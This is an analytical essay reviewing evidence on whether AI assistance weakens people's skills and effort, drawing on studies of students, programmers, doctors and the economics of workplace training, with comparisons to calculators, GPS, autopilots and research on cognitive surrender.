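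Before ChatGPT, college students' time on word problems was rising by about 0.7% per quarter relative to graph problems, and high school students' time was rising slightly too. If those trends would have continued, the true declines are larger, about 36% for college students and 37% for high school students. Rismanchian and colleagues use the smaller figures as their main results. They note that the earlier changes look partly cyclical, so the trends might not have continued.

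### The same types of problem under supervision

Rismanchian and colleagues also studied a placement test that more than 400 US colleges use to decide which maths course a new student can take. Some students take it under supervision at a testing centre, and others take it at home. Their data included 12.2 million response times on 70 questions.

After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems in the unsupervised tests fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, this relative time didn't change, with a plausible range from a 3.0% fall to a 3.1% rise. If students had become faster at word problems, or the questions had become easier, students should have been faster under supervision too. The difference is strong evidence that students were using AI in the unsupervised tests.

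The researchers measured what students knew using the supervised retest that many students take after practising in ALEKS. The program normally picks questions based on a student's earlier answers, which would distort the comparison, but about one question in 30 is an extra one assigned regardless of those answers. The researchers analysed 6,698 answers to these extra questions from mid-2020 to the end of 2025. They used nearly the same equation as before, but replaced time with the log odds of a correct answer.

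Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems, an odds ratio of 0.75. Odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, so a student who gets 80% of questions right has odds of 80 to 20, or 4. A 25% reduction would lower those odds to 3, which means 75% right. FutureEd describes a fall from about 80% to about 60% right as a reduction of roughly 25% in the odds, but that would lower the odds from 4 to 1.5, a reduction of more than 60%.

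The estimate is also imprecise. The plausible range for the odds ratio is 0.56 to 0.98, so a student who used to get 80% right might now get anywhere from 69% to just under 80%. The data included only about 300 answers per quarter, spread over 66 questions. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, randomly shuffling which questions were labelled as word problems. A difference at least as large as the real one appeared 5.6% of the time, or 2.7% when they shuffled labels only among questions of similar difficulty. The evidence for a loss of knowledge is therefore much weaker than the evidence that students spent less time.

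On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% relative to graph problems. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain both this rise and the fall on supervised tests, but the two changes could have different causes. Students could be using AI to cheat on unsupervised tests, while something else, such as weaker reading skills, makes word problems harder for them on supervised ones. Missed practice is a plausible explanation for the fall, but the rise on unsupervised tests doesn't prove it.

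The homework records and placement tests also cover separate groups of students, so the researchers couldn't check whether students who copied homework later got test questions wrong. Placement test scores reflect years of earlier schooling as well as practice in ALEKS. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

### Less able or less willing?

Under supervision, students spent as long on word problems as they had before ChatGPT, but they apparently got more of them wrong. The analyst would do the same if she had lost skill but not willingness. If the students had become unwilling to spend time on difficult problems, they should have answered faster under supervision too.

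But the placement test gives students a strong reason to try, since a poor result can delay their degree and add to their tuition. They might be less willing to work hard when less is at stake. Homework times for graph problems are better evidence of this, though Rismanchian and colleagues use them only as a comparison. Graph problems were hard to give to a chatbot, and students worked on them in the same everyday setting as word problems. Their time on graph problems stayed stable in every age group. If relying on AI for word problems had made students much less willing to do other demanding work, they should have started rushing through graph problems too.

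This is indirect evidence, because time is an imperfect measure of effort. A student who knows less may need longer to solve a problem, which could hide others giving up sooner. The paper also doesn't report how many students gave up on graph problems. The placement test would allow a better measure, since students can answer "I don't know". The rate of that answer on supervised tests before and after ChatGPT would be close to a skip rate, but the published analysis only separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

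The fall in homework time doesn't by itself show that students are less willing to work hard, since they had a new, easier option. Rismanchian and colleagues describe the fall as cognitive surrender, meaning that students adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. A student may do this with homework and still work hard on something a chatbot can't do.

### How lost skill could lead to more shortcuts

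Even if students are as willing to work as ever, losing skill could make them rely on AI more because they would be less likely to succeed without it. This loop differs from those that Liu and colleagues and Zohar and colleagues propose, which depend on changes in how effort feels or how motivated people are.

Suppose a student's homework, like the analyst's forecast, has a value of 4 if he works alone and 9 if he uses a chatbot, before he counts what he learns. He values what he learns by working alone at 5.5. That raises the value of working alone to 9.5, so he does his own homework.

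One week he is ill and pastes the problems into the chatbot. The next topic builds on the one he missed, so his chance of getting the homework right alone drops from 70% to 60%. Working alone is now worth 3 plus 5.5, or 8.5, and the chatbot is still worth 9. His attitude to effort stays the same throughout, but he uses the chatbot again, misses more practice, and finds the topic after that harder still. The work may also take him more effort as he falls behind, which would give him more reason to use the chatbot.

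The loop could also correct itself. According to Bjork and Bjork, practice adds most to storage strength after some forgetting, and people relearn things faster than they first learned them. An hour of work might therefore teach the student more after he has missed a topic than before. If what he learns becomes worth 7 to him, working alone is worth 10, and he goes back to it. A bad midterm might have the same effect by making him value learning more.

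But the student has to recognize this before it can change what he does. The Turkish students didn't notice that they had learned less, and people tend to mistake difficulty for a sign that study is going badly. In a review, de Bruin and colleagues look for ways to help learners start and keep going when effective study feels hard. If the student falls so far behind that he can't begin a problem, the difficulty is no longer desirable, and he might learn more by asking the chatbot for an explanation.

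Existing data fit the loop but don't establish it. In ALEKS, the gap between word problems and graph problems grew every quarter, as it would if missed practice led to more copying. It would also have grown if more students had discovered chatbots, or if the chatbots had improved. *Argus* (2026), a paper on detecting AI use in coursework, reports that students whose homework showed the fewest signs of AI averaged 73.6% on exams, compared with 42.5% for those whose homework showed the most. AI use may have weakened the lower-scoring group, or students who were already struggling may have used AI more. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) suggests a "dependency trap" after finding that homework scores no longer predicted exam scores in a third-semester calculus course. That finding shows that homework had become a poor measure of ability, but not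 that students were caught in a cycle.

Lin and Al-Hada point out that researchers still need to test such a cycle by following students over time. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a class a chatbot for one unit of a course, then let everyone choose whether to use it for the next. If the students who started with the chatbot chose it more often, researchers could test whether a short refresher on the first unit removed the difference. If it did, lost skill would be the likely cause. If students caught up in skill but still preferred the chatbot, habit or less willingness to make an effort would be a better explanation.

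## Skill at work, and who pays for building it

Unlike students, who practise in order to learn, people at work mostly learn as a by-product of getting something done. If an AI assistant builds the sales forecasts, a new analyst may never learn to build them, and an analyst who has built two hundred by hand may slowly lose the skill. The best evidence about newcomers comes from programmers, and about veterans from doctors.

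### Learning an unfamiliar tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. After a warm-up, everyone had 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. One was a timer that printed every second while other parts of the program ran. The other looked up records and handled missing ones. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the solution on request.

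Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a fairly large difference (Cohen's d of 0.74) that is unlikely to be chance. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group's average was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter below the other group's, though a summary of the study published by the AI company Anthropic describes it as 17% lower. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance.

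Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so these programmers had no skill to lose. Some of those with AI failed to gain one, and how they used the assistant seems to have mattered. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Time taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
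| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the 67% average for those who worked without AI. This doesn't show that asking questions protects learning, because people chose their own approach. The comparison is also between the better half of the AI users and everyone who worked without AI, and the better half of that second group must have averaged above 67%. The highest score in the table comes from only two people.

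One critic of the study, the blogger jenniferplusplus, argues in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* that the groups weren't comparable, because the programmers without AI also seem to have lacked code completion, an ordinary tool that fills in exact wording as they type. In a pilot, people without AI kept running out of time over details of syntax until the researchers added instructions. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison of speed, but it explains the quiz results less well. Stress and poor tools should have lowered the scores of the people without AI, yet they scored higher. The quiz also left out questions about writing code, where practice with syntax would have helped most.

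jenniferplusplus also doubts Shen and Tamkin's suggestion that people learned by running into errors, because the AI users who did the most debugging scored lowest. But those people had the AI resolve their errors, whereas people without it had to work out the causes themselves.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they hand over, but points out that they may do more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would need to do a third more of them to learn as much overall. In this study, saving two minutes out of 25 would leave time for only about 9% more. But half of the AI users spent much of their time retyping the AI's code, and Goedecke calculates that the rest were 25% faster than people without AI. That might nearly make up for learning less from each task, provided that each new task teaches something new, but a programmer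 who delegates similar tasks may learn the same few things each time.

Another critic, in sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read*, notes that programmers with one to three years of Python experience were much faster with AI and did not score significantly lower on the quiz. That subgroup was so small that the study could have missed a real loss. The critic's more serious objection is that the quiz came almost immediately after the task, so it didn't test whether the programmers could use Trio a week later, which is what an employer would care about.

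The programmers knew about the quiz, but they had no particular reason to want to know Trio, and the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as possible. Letting the AI write the code could have been a reasonable response to those instructions, so it is weak evidence of whether they would work hard at something they wanted to learn.

### Understanding code that AI wrote

Even a skilled programmer can fail to understand a particular piece of AI-written code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured this with 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short program by hand and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The tasks were to remove a line break from the end of a text, turn percentages into grades and calculate invoices. The researchers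 randomly varied which task each person did by hand, which they did with the chatbot and which they only read about.

The researchers then planted four errors in each program a participant had produced and five in a ready-made version of the third. They asked participants to find the errors without help. Participants hadn't known about this test, so they had no special reason to study the code beforehand.

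| Code | Errors found | Time spent looking | Time per error found, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

People understood code they had written with a chatbot less well than code they had written by hand, but much better than unfamiliar code. Differences in talent can't explain this, because the same people worked with all three kinds of code. The difference between handwritten and chatbot code was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Memory accounts for some of this difference. People said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their handwritten programs, compared with 34% in those written with the chatbot.

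The chatbot cut the average writing time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. Looking for errors afterwards took 30 seconds longer, so a programmer would have to inspect the code about 20 times to use up the ten minutes saved. For programs this small, using the chatbot seems worthwhile if only time matters. But people also missed about one more error for every three programs, and a single missed error in an invoice calculator might far outweigh the ten minutes saved. The balance could also be different in a large system that many people maintain for years.

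Participants who copied more of the chatbot's code, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error. As with Trio, people chose how much to do this themselves. About half rated their understanding of both programs equally, while 12 of 33 thought they understood their own code better and three thought the opposite. So some noticed the difference, unlike the Turkish students with the open chatbot. Seven said they avoid AI on hobby projects or when learning something new. By contrast, some developers in METR's study held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

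### Doctors who already had the skill

Deskilling is harder to study, because researchers need records of how well people did before they had AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses such records from four clinics in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

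The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Differences in patients' age and sex didn't explain the fall.

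This was an observational study with no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients and other trends over time as possible explanations for the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI (Science Media Centre España, 2025). Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. The increase was probably larger still, since Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after AI arrived.

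*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that doctors' skills declined after they used AI. A larger trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, done first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

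| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjusting for patients' characteristics, the researchers saw no sign that the doctors kept any of this improvement.

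The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, such as a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations after AI was removed. The two studies also counted different things, so doctors could have become worse at finding small adenomas without missing more of the larger polyps that the Norwegian trial recorded.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade once people stop using the tool.

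Timing also makes "deskilling" a doubtful name for the Polish result, because three months seems a very short time to lose a skill that someone has practised for 27 years. A change in attention is at least as plausible, since a doctor who gets used to boxes appearing around growths may search the screen less actively. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which doctors' eyes moved around less when they used such a system. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask doctors to find every growth in recorded colonoscopies before and after AI arrives. If the doctors did equally well both times but found fewer adenomas in their ordinary work, they would have kept the skill but stopped using it fully, perhaps without knowing it. That would be closer to a change in effort than a loss of ability.

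### The work that pays for training

Employers don't always want their staff to spend time learning. Goedecke points out that companies pay software engineers to deliver working code, and that an engineer who avoids AI in order to learn may be worse at the job. This was less of a problem when people learned from routine work they had to do anyway.

In *The AI Becker problem*, a post on the blog Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano explains how this arrangement paid for training. A law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. At 2,000 hours a year, that brings in $800,000 to $1.2 million, which covers the lawyer's salary and a good deal of teaching by senior colleagues. In return for this training, the junior lawyer accepts lower pay than the work would justify.

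Without such work, the employer faces a problem that the economist Gary Becker identified. Some skills, such as knowing the quirks of its twelve stores' records, are useful only to that employer. It can afford to teach these because no rival will pay extra for them. General skills are useful elsewhere too, so if the employer pays to teach them, a rival that spent nothing on the training can hire the worker away at a higher salary.

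Suppose a retail chain hires a new analyst for $50,000 a year, and teaching her takes up $20,000 worth of her senior colleagues' time:

| First year | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of her routine work | $55,000 | $0 |
| Value of her other work | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Her salary | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Her colleagues' teaching time | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Employer's gain or loss | +$5,000 | −$50,000 |

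After AI arrives, the employer still gets its forecasts but no longer needs her to produce them. Once trained, she can do work worth $90,000 a year for any retailer. Her employer could recover its $50,000 by paying her $65,000 a year for two years. But a rival could offer her $80,000 and still gain $10,000 a year, so she would probably leave.

The training would still be worthwhile, because it causes a one-time net loss of $50,000 and raises the value of her work by $70,000 every year. She could pay for it herself by working the first year for nothing, but few people can afford that, and a loan would be hard to get because a lender can't repossess a skill if she defaults. So even if she is eager to learn and her employer needs trained analysts, neither can easily pay for her training.

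The evidence is mixed on whether AI is already closing off these jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure. If such jobs disappear, young people will lose what AEI, an American think tank, describes as the first rungs of the career ladder, and even those willing to work hard will lose the chance to practise.

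### When a junior is still worth training

AI can also make trained people more productive, which gives employers a reason to keep training juniors. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model both effects. They assume that juniors work in exchange for training and that AI can do any task below a certain level. The result depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

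A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. A junior works for a senior without pay and learns gradually. The senior has to teach fast enough that the junior never gains by leaving early, but slowly enough to get plenty of work in return. If x is the yearly output of someone fully trained, r is the interest rate and training lasts T years, the junior's output has to start at x·e^(−rT) and grow at rate r. The value of all this work to the senior, in today's money, is

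T · x · e^(−rT)

This is highest when T = 1/r, so the junior starts at an output of x/e, or about 37% of a trained person's. If AI already works above that level, the senior must teach the junior more at the start to make them useful at all, which leaves less knowledge to exchange for work later.

If a fully trained person produces $100,000 a year and the interest rate is 20%, the bargain looks like this:

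| AI can do work worth up to | Ratio | Training lasts | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $37,000 or less | 2.7 or more | 5 years | $184,000 |
| $50,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $173,000 |
| $80,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | $89,000 |

In this version, a ratio slightly below e makes little difference. The senior loses only 6% when the ratio drops to 2, but more than half when it drops to 1.25. If recruiting and teaching a junior cost the senior $100,000 in time and money, training would no longer pay at a ratio of 1.25.

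The loss also reverses if AI raises what trained people can do. Suppose AI alone can do $80,000 worth of work, but an expert using it can do $300,000 worth. The ratio is then 3.75, and the senior can profitably train someone for the full five years. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. The model doesn't determine which is rising faster in a given job, so an employer would have to compare what its best trained people produce using AI with what AI produces alone.

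Kellogg Insight also discusses ways to keep training going when the ratio is too low. Juniors could agree to work for lower pay for some years after their training, which would prevent rivals from poaching them but leave the juniors worse off. Governments could subsidize training. Singapore, according to Silicon Continent, refunds employers up to 90% of wages for some kinds of training. Rayo prefers that universities teach more, so that graduates start above the level AI has reached, which would move the expense from employers to students and taxpayers.

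### What happens if everyone learns less

When a programmer solves an unusual problem and publishes the solution, other programmers benefit too. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model to study what happens to this shared knowledge if AI gives people less reason to learn.

They divide knowledge into general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation, such as a particular patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both, and specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. When people make an effort to learn about their own situation, they also add a little to general knowledge. They get almost no benefit from this contribution themselves, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to try.

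In the model, AI advises people on their own situations but adds nothing to general knowledge. As its advice improves, people gain less by finding things out themselves and put less effort into it. Their decisions may get better at first, but they contribute less to general knowledge. Effort remains equally burdensome throughout, so people learn less because they have less need to, not because they have become less willing to work.

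General knowledge also goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear. If X is how precise it is this year, c is what people's learning adds and s is how fast the world changes, next year's precision follows from

1/X_next = 1/(X + c) + s

Suppose X is 2 and s is 0.25. If people add 2 each year, X stays at 2. If AI permanently cuts their contribution to 1, X gradually falls to about 1.56 and stays there. Halving the contribution therefore lowers general knowledge by about a fifth.

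Knowledge collapses only if people contribute less and less as it shrinks. This can happen because general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile. A doctor who doesn't understand a disease, for example, gains little by examining the patient more carefully. Whether knowledge collapses depends on how strongly people respond to changes in the reward for effort, which economists call the elasticity of effort. If the elasticity is 4, a 1% fall in the reward makes people cut their effort by about 4%.

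The critical elasticity is 4. When general knowledge is very low, reducing it to a quarter halves the reward for effort, and maintaining the smaller stock takes only a sixteenth of the previous contribution. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort to a quarter, which is still enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 5, they cut it to 1/32, which is too little, and knowledge keeps falling towards zero.

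Above an elasticity of 4, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep it if AI's advice isn't too accurate, but beyond a certain accuracy that knowledge inevitably collapses. Below 4, knowledge settles at a positive level, but that level falls as AI improves. In both cases, Acemoglu and colleagues find that, under a mild technical condition, more accurate advice eventually makes people worse off. They therefore consider deliberately making AI's advice less accurate. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help in the model.

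*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls the proposal to limit accuracy politically infeasible and notes that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. An elasticity above 4 would mean that effort responds very strongly. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves expect effort to be less elastic where institutions require a minimum of learning, as medical schools do. Salaried researchers could have a similar effect, since society pays them to add to general knowledge. In the example above, even a contribution fixed at half its former level kept knowledge well above zero.

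*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, which is already false in parts of science. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins. They show that if AI adds some general knowledge but can't fully replace human contributions, the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge instead of none. If AI could fully replace those contributions, society would no longer need people to learn in order to maintain its knowledge, although people might still have reasons to learn.

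Other changes to the assumptions matter less or haven't been worked out. Acemoglu and colleagues get similar results when AI also helps people share knowledge, and when people can choose which kind of knowledge to pursue, as long as they can't separate the two kinds completely. But they still assume that advice about one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge. A patient can benefit from the right prescription without anyone nearby understanding the disease, so if general knowledge is already built into the AI's advice, people would lose less than the model predicts. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the generations in the model don't overlap, and argues that including older people would change its conclusions about collapse.

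The evidence from outside the model is suggestive at best. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the site's decline to people asking AI instead. Nobody loses anything when a programmer asks AI a question the site has already answered, but if the question is new and the answer stays in a private chat, the next programmer with the same problem can't find it.

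## Calculators, navigation and autopilots: what earlier tools did

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a god who offers an Egyptian king the art of writing. The king objects that people who can look things up will stop exercising their memory and will seem wise without having learned much. Critics of AI now make both complaints. The usual reply is that people have feared every labour-saving tool and coped with all of them. Margondai and colleagues point out that hardly anyone thinks literacy made people less intelligent.

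But people can manage well with a tool and still lose the skill it replaces. Few people today can recite a long epic from memory, and few miss being able to. The king may have been right that memory would suffer but overestimated how much it would matter. Researchers have measured how more recent tools affected the skills they replaced.

### Calculators

The argument over calculators was much like the one over AI. *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, a 1987 Los Angeles Times article, reported that 20% to 50% of US elementary classes used calculators to some extent. Some parents and teachers feared that children would never really learn to add, subtract, multiply and divide. Supporters thought calculators would free children to think about how to solve a problem.

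By then, Hembree (1984) had already reviewed the evidence in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combining 529 results from 79 research reports that covered kindergarten to the end of high school. When students used calculators alongside traditional teaching, the average student got better at pencil-and-paper maths, both in plain exercises and in problem solving. The exception was Grade 4 (age nine or ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to harm basic skills. Students who used calculators also liked maths more and were more confident in their ability. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the review in 1986.

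Aimee Ellington's 2003 review of 54 studies separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that didn't. Students' skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests didn't allow calculators, the results were mixed, though calculators did not hold back students' skills overall. The evidence on unaided performance is therefore less encouraging than the usual summary that calculators improve maths skills.

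The Grade 4 result could be a fluke, since a review of many grades may turn up one odd result by chance. But many children of that age are still learning long multiplication and division, so calculators may have replaced the practice they needed most. In the other grades, the benefit came from adding calculators to ordinary lessons, where students presumably still did plenty of sums by hand. These reviews therefore can't show what would happen to a child who used a calculator from the start and never practised without it.

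### Satellite navigation

Drivers who use GPS have no teacher making them practise without it. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, estimated 50 regular drivers' lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested the drivers in virtual mazes without it. In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw the paths two at a time and learned which one in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned that an object lay just to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would often choose the wrong path.

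Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on their first attempt after the change (a correlation of −0.22, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). In a second maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps (−0.22). These correlations account for only 5% to 7% of the differences between people, and the heavier GPS users learned the original mazes about as quickly as everyone else.

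Thirteen of the drivers returned for testing about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures, including map drawing. But the estimates are very imprecise with so few people, and the main maze score was not clearly related to GPS use.

People with a poor sense of direction may simply use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But these ratings were a bad guide to how people did in the mazes. Drivers who rated themselves higher did slightly worse once the paths had changed. Poor navigators may therefore have relied on GPS without realizing they were poor navigators.

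Experiments in which researchers decide who gets GPS can avoid this problem, but their results are much less consistent. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies. Five asked people about their GPS habits and tested their knowledge of an environment, and all found that heavier users knew less. Six others had people explore a place with or without GPS. GPS users learned less about the place in two of these experiments and more in two others, and the remaining two found no difference. A single trip may be too short to do any harm, or the surveys may mostly show what kind of person relies on GPS. Miola and colleagues found no clear relationship between GPS use and how well people find their way, and judged that 69% of the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias.

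### Autopilots

Airline pilots resemble the analyst more closely than drivers do, because they have trained for years, hand most of the routine work to a machine and must take over if it fails. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the plane by hand and read the instruments well, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

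Margondai and colleagues call aviation the best-established model of how automation affects skill. But Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the pilots they tested did the same tasks before using automation, so some may never have been good at them. They also had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation. The pilots whose minds wandered most while the automation was flying tended to do worst, which suggests that it matters whether pilots keep following what the automation is doing.

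If the analyst is like these pilots, she will still be able to write a formula after a year with her AI assistant, but she may be slower to notice that a total looks wrong or to work out which of the twelve stores sent bad figures.

### Search engines and memory

The best-known study of the internet and memory, published by Sparrow and colleagues in 2011, reported that people remembered less of what they had read if they expected to be able to look it up later. Margondai and colleagues note that parts of this research have repeatedly failed to replicate, and they cite it only as historical background. One failure came in a large project that repeated well-known social science experiments, but that project tested a different claim from the same paper, that hard trivia questions make people think of computers. Its result therefore doesn't settle whether people remember less when they expect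 to look things up.

Grinschgl and colleagues provide better evidence from three experiments, each with 172 participants. People copied patterns on a screen and could either memorize a pattern or keep looking back at it. Those who relied more on looking did better at the copying but worse on a later, unexpected memory test, as Oertel and colleagues report. In the third experiment, though, people who had to rely on looking but knew about the test almost made up the difference in memory. They looked back just as much but were also trying to learn the patterns.

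Forgetting a pattern one never tried to remember is also different from having a worse memory. Margondai and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, which found that those who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. People whose minds are failing may give up their computers and phones, so this doesn't prove that technology protects the mind. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that handing small mental tasks to machines causes a general decline.

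### Which skills survive

The skills most at risk are the ones the tool takes over. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to decide what to calculate. Turn-by-turn directions remove the need to notice where one is, and heavy GPS users noticed fewer landmarks. People seem to keep more of a skill if they learned the basics before they got the tool and still practise without it. That would explain why calculators did little harm in ordinary lessons, and why Grade 4 might be an exception.

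This pattern is only a rough guide, because it comes from comparing very different studies after their results were known. The pilots also don't fit it neatly, since they kept their manual skills with little practice. Movements repeated thousands of times may stay with someone for years without practice, but the ability to keep track of a changing situation may not. If so, the pilots' lasting manual skills are less reassuring for people who use AI for thinking.

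None of these studies measured willingness to exert effort directly, and the closest evidence is mixed. Students with calculators liked maths more, contrary to what critics might expect. But *How is GPS used?* found that people who depend more on GPS tend to explore their surroundings less and feel more anxious about finding their way. Dependence on GPS might discourage people from exploring, or anxious people might depend on it more. So even if people coped with every earlier tool, we would still know little about whether the tools made them less willing to do hard things.

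### Offloading and surrender

Generative AI may also break the pattern. Earlier tools mostly took over storing and calculating, but Mittal and colleagues observe that AI can also take over comprehension, reasoning, planning and creative work. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that this makes cognitive surrender possible, where a person just adopts the AI's answer. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, the person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole. Rismanchian and colleagues also use the term cognitive surrender for students copying homework answers from AI.

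The analyst offloads if she has the assistant add up the sales from twelve stores, then compares the total with last week's and asks why it has fallen. She has surrendered if she asks the assistant for the forecast and sends it without checking it, even though it may be identical to the one she would have produced by offloading.

To test how often people surrender, Shaw and Nave used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and another 238 could ask a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, with a confident explanation each time.

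People who had the chatbot asked it about slightly more than half of the questions. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers than people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. In a third, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents for each correct answer, were entered in a lottery and were told after every question whether they had got it right. The table shows the share of correct answers in the first and third experiments, including those from people who had the chatbot but didn't ask it.

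| | No AI | AI would give the right answer | AI would give the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

With pay and feedback, people rejected 42% of the wrong advice, up from 20%. Many could catch the chatbot's mistakes but hadn't had enough reason to try, or hadn't known that it made so many. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the same people got both the money and the feedback. Either way, they scrutinized the advice more within minutes, which would be surprising if using AI had left them unable or permanently unwilling to think.

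### How much of this was surrender?

Across the three experiments, people who asked the chatbot followed its wrong answers 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. They count only the 20% of cases where people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one as offloading. In the remaining 7%, people rejected the wrong answer but still got the question wrong.

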